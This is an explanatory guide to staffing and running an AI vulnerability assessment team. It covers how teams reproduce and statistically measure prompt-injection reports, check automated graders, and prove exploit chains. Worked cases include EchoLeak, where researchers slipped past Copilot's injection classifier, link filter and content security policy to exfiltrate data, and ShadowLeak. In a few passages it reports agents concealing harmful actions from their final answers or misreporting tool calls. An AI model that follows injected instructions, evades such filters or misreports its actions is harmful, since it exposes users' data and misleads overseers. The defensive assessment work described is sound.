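# Staffing an AI vulnerability assessment team: AI security, model engineering, application security, product and legal roles

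## What is an AI vulnerability, and what does the team that assesses it do?

An AI vulnerability is a weakness in an AI system, either in its model or the software around it, that lets someone violate a security property or a stated policy. The security properties are the usual ones in computing: confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (only the right people can change it) and availability (the service keeps running). Companies hear about such weaknesses from outside researchers, customers and their own testers. Someone then has to find out whether the report is true, what causes the problem and how far it reaches, and see the repair and publication through. Published guidance recommends that security staff, the engineers who build or run the model, and product and legal representatives share this work.

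### Model, system and surrounding software

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model turns input text into useful output text. The model cannot open a mailbox or run a program on its own. Ordinary software around it assembles the input, fetches documents, checks permissions and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. The AI system consists of the model, this software and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is placed before every conversation.

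A prototype called MathGPT shows why the separation matters. It is one of the cases in *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), published by OWASP, a non-profit that issues guidance on software security. MathGPT passed users' questions to GPT-3, an OpenAI model, which wrote Python code to solve them, and the application then ran that code. Researchers entered a prompt that made the model write code to print the server's secret settings, including an API key, which gives access to a paid service. The code was harmless as text, but the key leaked because the application ran it with too little isolation from the server's secrets. Training the model to refuse such requests would have made the attack harder, but proper isolation would have protected the key even if the model had written the code.

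### Vulnerabilities, flaws and incidents

Security practitioners have long defined vulnerabilities broadly. The Software Engineering Institute's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. A configuration, a design decision or an unexpected interaction between two systems can be enough, even without a defect in code.

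In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use almost the same wording to define a flaw, but widen the policy from security to safety and other undesirable effects. A lending model that rates one demographic group lower than another for no good reason has a flaw, even if no attacker is involved. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee had argued in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* for a disclosure process with this wider scope because reports of algorithmic harm had only ad hoc channels.

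An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred. For example, Air Canada's customer-service chatbot told a passenger about a bereavement fare policy that did not exist, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. Nobody had attacked the chatbot. Researchers at the firm Aim Security found a weakness, EchoLeak, that let a specially written email make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out data from its working context without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness, and OWASP reports that no customers were compromised. EchoLeak is a vulnerability but not an incident under the definitions of Longpre and colleagues. OWASP lists it among its incident cases because its own definition includes any outcome that raises risk. OWASP concedes that no definition of an AI incident is widely accepted, so a team has to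 choose its own before the first report arrives.

Prompt injection and jailbreaks recur in these reports. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as an instruction. In one demonstration against Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, hidden text on a page caused the agent to collect private data from the user's logged-in session and send it to an outside site. A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce content its developer trained or configured it to refuse, as when a user obtains forbidden instructions by asking for them as a scene in a novel. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, gives the two terms overlapping definitions, since both include getting past a model's safeguards. When assessing an attack, it helps to ask who is harmed, because the Operator attack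 exposed the user's private data, while the request for a novel scene gives the user something the developer wanted to withhold.

### The stages of a report

Vulnerability handling already has a settled order. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates vulnerability repairs. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts an international standard, ISO/IEC 30111, and lists discovery and reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment of the fix. The *CSIRT Services Framework v2.0* from FIRST, the international association of incident response teams, lists root-cause analysis separately from triage and from developing a remedy. Combining the two lists and counting the retest separately gives seven stages.

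Suppose a researcher reports that a hidden sentence in an invoice makes a company's AI assistant email a customer's file to a stranger. The team first records what it needs to repeat the attack. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Developers told them that a useful report names the model, its version, the access channel and the location, because people use the same model through many products and modes. Most of the 12 systems collected only the model's name or left the other details to free text. The number of fields ranged from 7 on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI.

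Validation establishes that the behaviour is real and repeatable, and that it violates something that matters. It includes exploit validation, which shows that an attacker with stated access (here, anyone who can send an invoice) can cause a stated harm (the loss of a customer's file).

The team then scopes the weakness, determining which models, versions, products, users and suppliers it affects and whether the company's published policy accepts reports of that kind. OWASP calls the extent of the damage the "blast radius" and includes in it the datasets behind the model, the applications that use its output, the decisions people made based on that output, and other AI systems downstream.

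In root-cause analysis, the team looks for a component or condition that stops the failure when changed and brings it back when restored. In the invoice case, the team could withdraw the assistant's permission to email strangers and see the leak stop, then restore the permission and see it return. Changing how the assistant reads invoices might pass the same test. A failure can therefore be fixed in more than one place, and the team has to choose where to fix it.

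CoSAI sorts repairs by level. A team can remove bad data, return to an earlier version of the model, change the system prompt and the controls around it, or filter the output. The team then retests by repeating the original attack, and CoSAI adds penetration tests and red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker.

The last step is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder, the affected vendors and sometimes a neutral coordinator agree on a fix and on when to publish. In a 2026 joint guide, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partners including the NSA and agencies in Japan and the Netherlands advise suppliers to run a coordinated disclosure programme.

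In practice, teams follow this order loosely. A team may switch off a tool long before it knows the cause, and if the cause is in a shared component, everyone has to return to scoping.

### Where the ordinary routine comes under strain

Many software companies have a product security incident response team, or PSIRT, which handles vulnerability reports about the company's own products. FIRST's *PSIRT Services Framework v1.1* describes roughly this process: the team qualifies the report (decides whether it describes a vulnerability), reproduces the bug, manages the remedy, notifies and coordinates with those affected, and discloses the vulnerability. If a web form passes a visitor's input straight into a database query, for example, the same input usually produces the same leak, an engineer can point to the line that causes it, and the company can change that line because it owns the code.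 All three conditions are less likely to hold for AI systems.

CoSAI warns that a model will generally not produce exactly the same output twice, even from the same input and system prompt, so it asks teams to preserve the raw output. One failed attempt to repeat an attack is weak evidence that the attack doesn't work. If an attack works in 5% of independent attempts, an analyst who tries it five times has about a 77% chance of never seeing it work. Likewise, five failed attempts after a repair can make the repair look successful even if the attack still works.

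An AI system may also fail because of behaviour it learned, with no faulty line of code to correct. Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it, began posting hateful messages within hours of its release in 2016. Users had fed it such material without breaking into Microsoft's servers. The company shut Tay down within 24 hours. According to OWASP, root-cause analysis is much harder for these failures than after a conventional attack, partly because large models are opaque and even their developers may be unable to explain a given output.

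The model may belong to another company. A business that rents a model through an API can log its requests, compare today's answers with last month's and cut the connection, but it cannot inspect the weights. OWASP advises businesses in that position to demand a root-cause analysis from the provider. CoSAI makes providers responsible for the model's basic robustness and the infrastructure that serves it, and the businesses that build on it responsible for prompts, application-level filters and monitoring. A weakness in how the two companies' systems fit together may have no clear owner. *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between established disclosure practice and AI security, lists getting the right entity to take ownership of a vulnerability as one of the problems that still need research. A flaw in one model may also recur in dozens of products, while the people who report it often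 notify only one vendor, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, published in July 2026.

These are differences of degree. Ordinary software also has intermittent bugs, and most of it contains third-party libraries. Researchers still dispute whether AI vulnerabilities are a separate category or whether a data leak, for example, is the same problem however it happens. The guidance mostly recommends extending the existing routine. OWASP keeps the classic incident response positions and adds AI expertise.

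### Four roles, and where the division comes from

The AI security specialist knows how models can be attacked and judges whether a model's behaviour is a security problem. In the invoice case, this person recognises the prompt injection and designs variations of it to test how reliably it works.

The application security engineer tests the permissions, interfaces, tools and data flows of the software around the model. This engineer also validates the exploit, showing whether the customer's file can leave the company.

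The model engineer trains, adapts or serves the model and can inspect and change its data, weights, instructions and serving software. The engineer also does much of the root-cause analysis, at least where the company controls the model.

The product and legal representatives settle questions that the team cannot answer with laboratory tests. The product representative knows what the system should do, who uses it and what a shutdown would cost. The legal representative works out which notification duties apply and what the company may publish.

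An early model for a mixed team was the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) at Carnegie Mellon University. The university's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, from November 2023, announced a university-wide group of experts in cybersecurity, AI and machine learning. The team began operating partially that August and fully in October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, a report on a 2024 conference talk by two of the team's leaders. They said that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities, but that the complexity of AI systems complicates triage and diagnosis. One of them, Lauren McIlvenny, expected that at least a fifth of the team's structure would need to change. The team is still active in 2026 and reviews AI flaw reports alongside CERT/CC.

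OWASP followed in July 2025 with a much longer list. Its nine AI-specific roles are an AI security specialist, a machine learning engineer, a prompt injection and abuse analyst, a data scientist, a model governance lead, an ethics and risk advisor, an AI red-team lead, an AI product owner or business lead, and an MLSecOps lead, who secures the machine-learning infrastructure. The guide's role appendix includes all of these except the product owner and the MLSecOps lead, and it lists the legal and compliance advisor among the classic positions. OWASP does not expect nine separate hires, since the roles can overlap or be filled by outside advisers. CoSAI published a shorter list in October 2025.

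The nearest equivalents in the three lists are as follows, though the matching of titles is approximate.

| Role | Carnegie Mellon's team, per Infosecurity Magazine | OWASP | CoSAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI security specialist | AI/ML practitioners, threat intelligence researchers | AI security specialist, abuse analyst, AI red-team lead | Security analysts with AI knowledge |
| Application security engineer | No such title; system administrators and network engineers come closest | No such title; security analyst and MLSecOps lead come closest | No such title |
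| Model engineer | AI/ML practitioners | Machine learning engineer, data scientist | AI/ML engineers, data scientists |
| Product representative | None | AI product owner or business lead | Business stakeholders |
| Legal representative | None | Legal and compliance advisor | Legal and compliance experts |

The division into four roles is a pattern in guidance, not a standard. None of the three lists includes an application security engineer by name. That role comes more from ordinary product security, where somebody has to reproduce the bug. Carnegie Mellon's list has no product or legal member, which makes sense for a research institute that coordinates repairs to other people's systems. All three lists describe incident teams, although Carnegie Mellon's team also handles vulnerabilities, so a company that applies them to a report of an unexploited weakness is reasoning by analogy. OWASP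 drew its guide from a panel of experts. Both OWASP and CoSAI recommend charts of who is responsible for what, but neither compares the results of teams with and without these roles.

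## How does the AI security specialist tell a real vulnerability from an odd output?

Suppose a researcher reports a problem to a company that sells an email assistant. She says that when an incoming email contains a certain hidden instruction and the recipient asks the assistant to draft a reply, the draft sometimes includes text from other messages in the recipient's mailbox. The one screenshot she attaches may show a vulnerability, but the model may have made the text up, or the recipient may have asked for it. The AI security specialist finds out by repeating the test under known conditions and comparing the output with what the mailbox contained.

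### Stating the rule and the attacker's access

The specialist first writes down the rule that the assistant allegedly broke. Here the rule could be that a draft must not include content from a message that the draft's addressee never received. "Protect the user's privacy" would be too vague to test, because two people could read the same draft and disagree about whether it broke the rule.

Vague rules have distorted published results. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined ten prompts from an earlier jailbreak study. That study had reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in its political activities category. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts, while seven were borderline and two broke no rule. A model could therefore look highly vulnerable mainly because it answered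 questions that the policy did not clearly forbid.

The specialist also checks what the user asked the assistant to do. The grading instructions in *MetaPI* (2026), a method for building prompt-injection tests, exclude any action that is part of the user's legitimate task. If the recipient had asked the assistant to quote last week's message to the sender, quoting it would be correct behaviour.

The specialist then states what the attacker can see and do. In the example, the attacker can send an email but cannot read the mailbox, change the system prompt or choose what the recipient asks for. Testers can easily give themselves more knowledge or control than that. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Each participant controlled one piece of outside data, such as an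 email, but could also read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. The organisers call this more permissive than real conditions and treat their results as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. The researcher in the example may have had a similar advantage without noticing, because if she tested on her own mailbox, she could ask for the specific message she wanted.

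### Recording the runs

The specialist sets up a test mailbox to keep customers' mail out of the experiment, then runs the attack 50 times, each in a fresh session. The log of each run contains the model version, system prompt, settings, messages the software retrieved and any tool calls (the model's requests for the software to do something). OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* recommends a similar record because a small change to a model, prompt, retrieval source or tool can invalidate earlier results.

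Settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, can matter more than they seem to. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts on two Llama 2 chat models, drawing 49 responses per prompt under each of 49 configurations. The chance that a single response succeeded stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. More randomness raised many prompts from almost no chance of success to a small one, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries. A tester who doesn't know the temperature the researcher used may therefore fail to repeat a real result.

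As a control, the specialist runs the same email another 50 times without the hidden instruction. If other people's messages appear in the drafts about as often, the instruction is not the cause, and the report probably describes an ordinary data leak, such as a search step that fetches too many messages. Suppose instead that the attack runs produce seven disclosures and the control runs produce none. If the instruction had no effect, all seven would occur in the attack runs only about 0.6% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

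### Checking whether the leak is real

Language models produce plausible text whether or not it is true, so a model asked for a password may invent one that doesn't work. To check whether a leak is real, the specialist compares the "leaked" value with the real one. An outside researcher usually can't do this because she has no access to the real value. Getting the same answer in several sessions is only weak evidence of a leak, because a model can repeat an invented answer.

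Planted markers make the comparison safe and easy. Before the runs, the specialist adds messages to the test mailbox that contain long random strings and a few invented facts, such as a meeting in a café that doesn't exist. If one of the random strings appears in a draft, it came from the mailbox. The model has practically no chance of guessing the string, and it can't have learned it in training because the specialist created it afterward.

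In the example, an automatic grader (a second model that reads the drafts) flags nine of the 50 drafts. Six contain a planted string, and a seventh mentions the café in different words. The other two quote a colleague's message that was never in the mailbox, so the final count is seven disclosures in 50 runs. A search for the exact strings would have found six, and the grader on its own would have reported nine.

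Claims about actions need the same check. An assistant may report that it has sent an email when the log shows no such tool call, or it may leave out an action that it took. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a successful attack generally had to make the agent take the harmful action and leave it out of its final answer, so someone who read only the answer would have missed it. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), another set of prompt-injection tests, therefore scores the tool calls and the emails that the agent actually sent. Under the grader's instructions in *LivePI* (2026), the presence of the attacker's instruction in an email or a retrieved document does not count as success unless the agent also acted on it.

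### What seven in 50 means

The observed rate is 7/50, or 14%. Another 50 runs would probably give a somewhat different number, so the specialist reports a range as well. The Wilson interval suits small counts:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate (0.14), $n$ is the number of runs (50) and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The centre is 0.166 and the margin is 0.096, so the interval runs from about 7% to 26%. The simpler textbook formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly near zero. With no successes in 50 runs, it would give an interval of zero width, which would wrongly imply that the attack is impossible.

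An attacker can send more than one email, so an attack that fails six times out of seven may still be dependable when repeated. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p = 0.14$ and ten emails, this is $1 - 0.86^{10}$, or about 78%. Across the Wilson interval for $p$, it ranges from roughly 51% to 95%.

Some companies nevertheless set a minimum rate. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a bug bounty for safety problems that requires a third-party prompt injection to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The assistant's 14% would fall well short, and even the top of the interval is only about half the required rate. A threshold like this limits which reports a programme accepts, so staff have fewer to chase, but the weaknesses it excludes can still be harmful.

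The specialist also needs to state the denominator. If five of the 50 runs had crashed before producing a draft, the rate would be 14% of all runs or 15.6% of the runs that finished. *MetaPI* records runs without a usable verdict separately for this reason. The gap can be much larger. Participants in the competition made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions. Neither figure is comparable with the assistant's 14%, because the participants were trying many different attacks and the specialist is repeating one.

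### Testing the repair

Suppose the company changes the assistant and the specialist repeats the 50 runs without a disclosure. At 95% confidence, the true disclosure rate could still be as high as 5.8%, which is the value of $p$ that solves $(1-p)^{50} = 0.05$. At that rate, at least one of ten emails would succeed about 45% of the time. To bring the limit below 1%, the specialist would need 299 runs without a disclosure.

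The clean result does show that something changed. If the rate were still 14%, fifty clean runs in a row would happen about 0.05% of the time. A ten-run retest would have been much less informative, since an unrepaired assistant would pass it 22% of the time.

### When the attempts are not independent

These calculations hold only if every run has the same chance of success and no run affects another. Fresh sessions help because an assistant that remembers earlier conversations could carry something over between runs. If the software returns the same stored response 50 times, that counts as one observation. If the provider updates the model during testing, the results before and after the update come from different systems.

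An average success rate can also mislead when an attack works much better on some mailboxes than on others. If the 50 runs used five mailboxes, ten runs each, and all seven disclosures came from one of them, the average would still be 14%, but the attack would work about 70% of the time on that mailbox and perhaps never on the others. Sending ten emails to a randomly chosen mailbox would then produce a disclosure about 20% of the time, far below the 78% that the formula gives.

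In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes an experiment with an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The attacks tried to make the agent carry out five malicious tasks, including sending out an authentication code and running a downloaded program. On average, they succeeded 57% of the time with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt in every case had a 57% chance of success, nearly all cases would have succeeded within 25 attempts. The chances must have differed widely between cases, so the specialist should report results by task and mailbox as well as overall.

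A real attacker also reads the reply to a failed attack, rewords her email and tries again, so her tenth attempt may be far more likely to succeed than her first. In the same work, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute used some of the tasks to develop new attacks against this model, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The model is now two years old, so its rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the size of the jump is still a good reason to read the assistant's 14% as the success rate of one particular email. After a repair, the specialist should also test reworded attacks, because the repair may block only the original wording.

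### Checking the grader

A person can read 50 drafts in an afternoon. For thousands of outputs, testers usually rely on a model as grader, and its errors go straight into the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the grader recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. One system nonetheless measures 46% and the other 60%, because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two. False positives matter most when real successes are rare. With a false-positive rate of 5%, 50 runs of a perfectly safe assistant would produce two or three apparent leaks.

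*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 preprint, reports that automatic graders can be close to useless on attack outputs. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and used five attack methods on four open-weight models. An automatic grader first picked out the responses that looked harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of these on a five-point scale. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other automatic graders often performed near chance. One of them, JailJudge, would score a randomly chosen harmful response from one Llama model above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where guessing gives 50%.

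Grading errors changed which attack looked best. One method, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the response that a grader rates most likely to be harmful. Each try is another chance for the grader to make a mistake. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest measured success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives. Adding more graders didn't solve the problem, because on some kinds of request nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

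These numbers describe hard cases, because people labelled only responses that the first grader had already flagged. That left out the plain refusals that any grader would get right and any real successes that the first grader had missed. The labellers also judged whether the model was willing to comply, not whether its answer was correct, so malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful. That standard may be reasonable for a jailbreak, but it would be wrong for an alleged leak, because an invented message discloses nothing.

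*PISmith* (2026), a study of automated prompt injection, reports more encouraging results. Two people independently labelled 200 responses according to whether the model had carried out the attacker's task. They agreed with each other on all 200 and with the automatic grader, GPT-4o-mini, on 196. In the other four, the grader had accepted a partial or ambiguous success. The two studies probably differ partly because whether a response did a particular thing is a narrower question than whether it is harmful, though they also used different models and attacks.

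The grader's verdict also depends on the text it receives. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of attacks and defences, reports that the share of the same saved outputs that the HarmBench grader called harmful changed by 71 to 87 percentage points depending on whether it received the original harmful request or the attacker's disguised version. Simple text matching avoids that problem but tends to miss real successes, and *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises four of the five benchmarks it reviewed for relying mainly on strict matching. Grzelak, Olive and Pande also warn in *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, a Google white paper, that an attacker's text can pass through the tested model's output and mislead the model that grades it.

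A careful set-up therefore gives the grader as little to judge as possible. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, software extracts a single field, such as the body of an email to one recipient. The grader then answers one yes-or-no question about it three times, and at least two votes must be yes for the answer to count as yes. Repeated votes from one model correct occasional slips but not a consistent misreading, so a person still has to check a sample. For the email assistant, the specialist should read all 50 drafts, because checking only the nine that the grader flagged would reveal false alarms but not the leaks it missed.

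### Classifying the attack

Once the behaviour is confirmed, the specialist decides what kind of attack it is. OWASP AI Exchange sorts threats by where the attacker gets in. Some attacks use the model's ordinary input, for example to inject instructions, extract data, copy the model through repeated queries or exhaust its computing resources. Others tamper with data or the model during development. A third group targets the running system by other routes, for example to steal users' inputs.

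The assistant's weakness is a prompt injection, and its effect is disclosure. The tests have ruled out the main alternatives. A faulty search step would have leaked mail in the control runs too, and memorised training data could not have contained strings that the specialist invented last week. OpenAI's public safety programme accepts prompt injections that expose a user's data but excludes jailbreaks, so misclassifying the weakness could send a valid report to the wrong queue or get it rejected.

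### Where the specialist's knowledge stops

The specialist's advantage is mostly knowing what to expect, since a good conventional tester could carry out most of these steps after some instruction and the statistics are not specific to AI. Someone used to ordinary software may close a report after three failed attempts to reproduce it, or accept a convincing password as genuine. The specialist knows that a model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as parts of one input, with no reliable barrier between them, and knows which rewordings are worth trying when the first version fails. It also helps to know which attacks are likely to transfer between models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, while the reverse did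 not hold.

That expertise can also narrow a tester's view. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in the model and neglect the applications and organisations around it, and they recommend teams that combine several professions. They base this on experience in cybersecurity rather than a measured comparison of teams, but the email case fits their argument. The specialist can show that about one draft in seven contains somebody else's message. The application security engineer has to test the mail software and its permissions to find out whether such a draft can leave the company before the user has read it. The experiment also doesn't explain why the model follows the hidden instruction, and people who know how customers use the product have to rate the severity.

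## How does the application security engineer prove that a flaw can be exploited?

An attacker gains nothing from a draft containing someone else's message while the draft sits unread in the recipient's own mailbox. The application security engineer must find out what would have to happen for the text to reach the attacker, and which control in the software should have stopped it.

### The chain from input to harm

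An exploit against an AI system usually has four steps: untrusted input enters the system, the model acts on it, a permission or interface allows the action, and the attacker gains data or control. The engineer tests each step separately, then runs the full sequence at least once, because steps that work alone may not work together.

Suppose the email assistant has an optional setting that sends replies to routine questions automatically. The engineer's plan might look like this:

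| Link | Test | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input enters | Send the email from an outside account, through the normal spam and content filters | The delivered message and the filters' verdicts |
| The model acts on it | Ask for a draft in the usual way and look for planted strings | The full input to the model, the messages retrieved, the model version and the draft |
| A permission or interface lets the action through | Check whose permissions the mailbox search used and what the software checks before sending | Permission settings, search and tool-call logs, the rule that approved the sending |
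| Data reaches the attacker | Watch an outside mailbox that the team controls | The received message, with the planted string and the time of arrival |

Testers who paste a hidden instruction straight into the assistant learn how the model reacts to it, but they don't test whether an outsider could get it past the filters.

The engineer can test the sending step without the model. She writes a draft by hand that contains a planted string, passes it to the sending software and sees whether it goes out. A few runs are enough, because the result doesn't depend on the model. Grzelak and colleagues recommend putting fixed filters around a model partly because engineers can check them with predictable tests. If the software sends every such draft, the full chain succeeds about as often as the model produces one, which was 14% of the time in the specialist's runs.

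To see how bad the result could get, she lists everything the assistant can do. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises developers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. If the assistant can also delete messages or set up forwarding, she tests those actions too.

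The application security engineer should prove that data got out with evidence from the site that received it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a weakness in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when users connected it to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email could make the research agent find private data in the inbox and send it to an outside site. The request came from ChatGPT's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring could miss it.

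The engineer reports what the attack on the email assistant requires with automatic sending off and on. With it off, the recipient has to send the draft without noticing the extra text, but with it on, the attack requires no human mistake.

### Proving it safely

Most of the precautions are standard in security testing. The specialist's test mailbox can serve as the victim's account, and the engineer adds a second account for the attacker. The team owns both. Where possible, she works on an isolated copy of the product that has the same model version, system prompt and permissions but can send mail only to the team's own address. She also records how the copy differs from the real product, since a missing filter would make the attack look easier than it is.

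According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), the security research group Zenity Labs used Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making AI agents, in 2025 to rebuild an agent designed by the consulting firm McKinsey. The group showed that an email could make the copy reply with customer data. Testing a copy kept McKinsey's real customers out of the experiment, but it could show only that the design can leak, not that the original had the same permissions and filters.

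The proof should do as little harm as possible. To prove a leak, extracting one planted string is enough. If the attack runs commands, the engineer can have it write a fixed word to a temporary file. AI systems need extra care because a model may do more than the tester intended. An instruction to fetch "the most sensitive message" could retrieve a real one, so the test instruction should name the planted message. The engineer should also disconnect any tools the test doesn't need.

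She also decides before she starts when she will stop. Once the planted string reaches the outside mailbox, she has shown the impact and has no reason to extract anything else. She can read the permission settings to find out how far the access extends. If a real person's data turns up, she stops at once, keeps only what she needs as evidence and tells the legal representative.

Outside researchers often have to stop earlier. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 73% set rules for testers' behavior and 67% offered some legal protection, compared with 39% and 18% of the other policies. One vendor prohibits any action that could harm its language-model systems, while eight exclude some AI reports because the impact is not demonstrable enough. A careful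 researcher may therefore stop before the last step of an exploit and have her report rejected for lack of impact. The company's engineer can complete the exploit on a copy of the system, so she shouldn't close a report just because the researcher stopped early.

### EchoLeak from start to finish

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats and passing the results to a language model. In EchoLeak, the attacker had no account and could only send an email to an employee. The attack worked only if the employee later asked Copilot something during normal work.

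*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the finders' own account of exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft used a classifier to block prompt injections in incoming text. The researchers worded the instructions in their email as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let the email through. Copilot also had to retrieve the email when the employee asked a question, so the researchers made the email cover many common workplace topics. Ravia says this worked for various questions but gives no success rate.

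Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the model followed the instructions in it and put the most sensitive information it could find into a web address. The sender had no right to see that information, but Copilot could read it with the employee's permissions. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and compares it to a low-privilege program getting a more privileged one to act for it.

The researchers still had to get the data out. Copilot removed ordinary outside links from its answers, but its filter missed an alternative way of writing them, so an attack could work if the employee clicked one link. To avoid the click, the researchers replaced the link with an image, because a browser fetches images automatically and the request could carry the data. The page's content security policy, a list of sites from which it may load material, blocked requests to sites not on the list. A route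 through SharePoint, which was on the list, worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Finally, the researchers found a Microsoft Teams service, also on the list, that would fetch any outside address it received. The browser sent the request to Teams, which passed it on to the attacker's server.

The attack crossed several trust boundaries. Outside text entered a context that also held internal documents, text from an unprivileged sender directed a system with an employee's access, and internal data left through a Microsoft service that the browser trusted. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) matches each step to controls that should have applied, such as input validation, least privilege (giving each component only the access it needs) and limits on where information may flow. These controls come from a general US government catalogue for computer systems.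 An application security engineer would recognise the incomplete link filter and the approved service that fetches arbitrary addresses as flaws, but getting past the classifier took some knowledge of how language models and their filters work.

Aim reported the weakness to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral date the first repair work to April and the full fix, on Microsoft's servers, to May. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the weakness in the wild and that customers did not need to take any action. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now strips the alternative links and embedded images from outside content. They also mention reports of new options to exclude outside messages from some Copilot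 answers, which would make those answers less complete.

Microsoft scored the weakness 9.3 out of 10 (critical) on CVSS, the standard severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5 (high). GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record, shows where they differ. Both judged that an attacker could exploit it over the network without an account or the victim's help, and that the loss of confidentiality was high. Only Microsoft judged that the attacker could alter some data and that the harm crossed from one security authority to another, which CVSS calls a change of scope. The change of scope raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the limited ability to alter data adds the remaining 0.7. The engineer's record of which boundaries the attack crossed can therefore change the score by more than a point.

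A similar disagreement followed in June 2026 over SearchLeak, another data-theft chain in Copilot. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5 because the victim had to click a link, while NVD scored it 7.5 because it judged that no user action was needed. An engineer with a working proof of concept can settle that point by testing whether any data leaks when nobody clicks the link.

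### A coding assistant and a model file

An advisory from 3 February 2026 concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which can run commands on a programmer's computer and asks for confirmation before some of them. NVD's *CVE-2026-24887 Detail* describes an error in how Claude Code read commands that use `find`, a standard program that searches for files and can start other programs. The error let untrusted commands run without the confirmation prompt. To exploit it reliably, an attacker had to get text into the model's context, for example through a file the assistant would read. Anthropic fixed the error in version 2.0.72, and OSV's *GHSA-qgqw-h4xq-7w8w* (2026) rates the error's severity at 7.7.

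The confirmation prompt was meant to protect the programmer when the model proposed a dangerous command, which an attacker could supply through prompt injection. The engineer can test that protection without the model by giving a long list of commands to the code that reads them and checking which ones trigger the confirmation prompt. If that code read commands correctly, it would stop this route whatever the model wrote, as with isolation in the MathGPT case.

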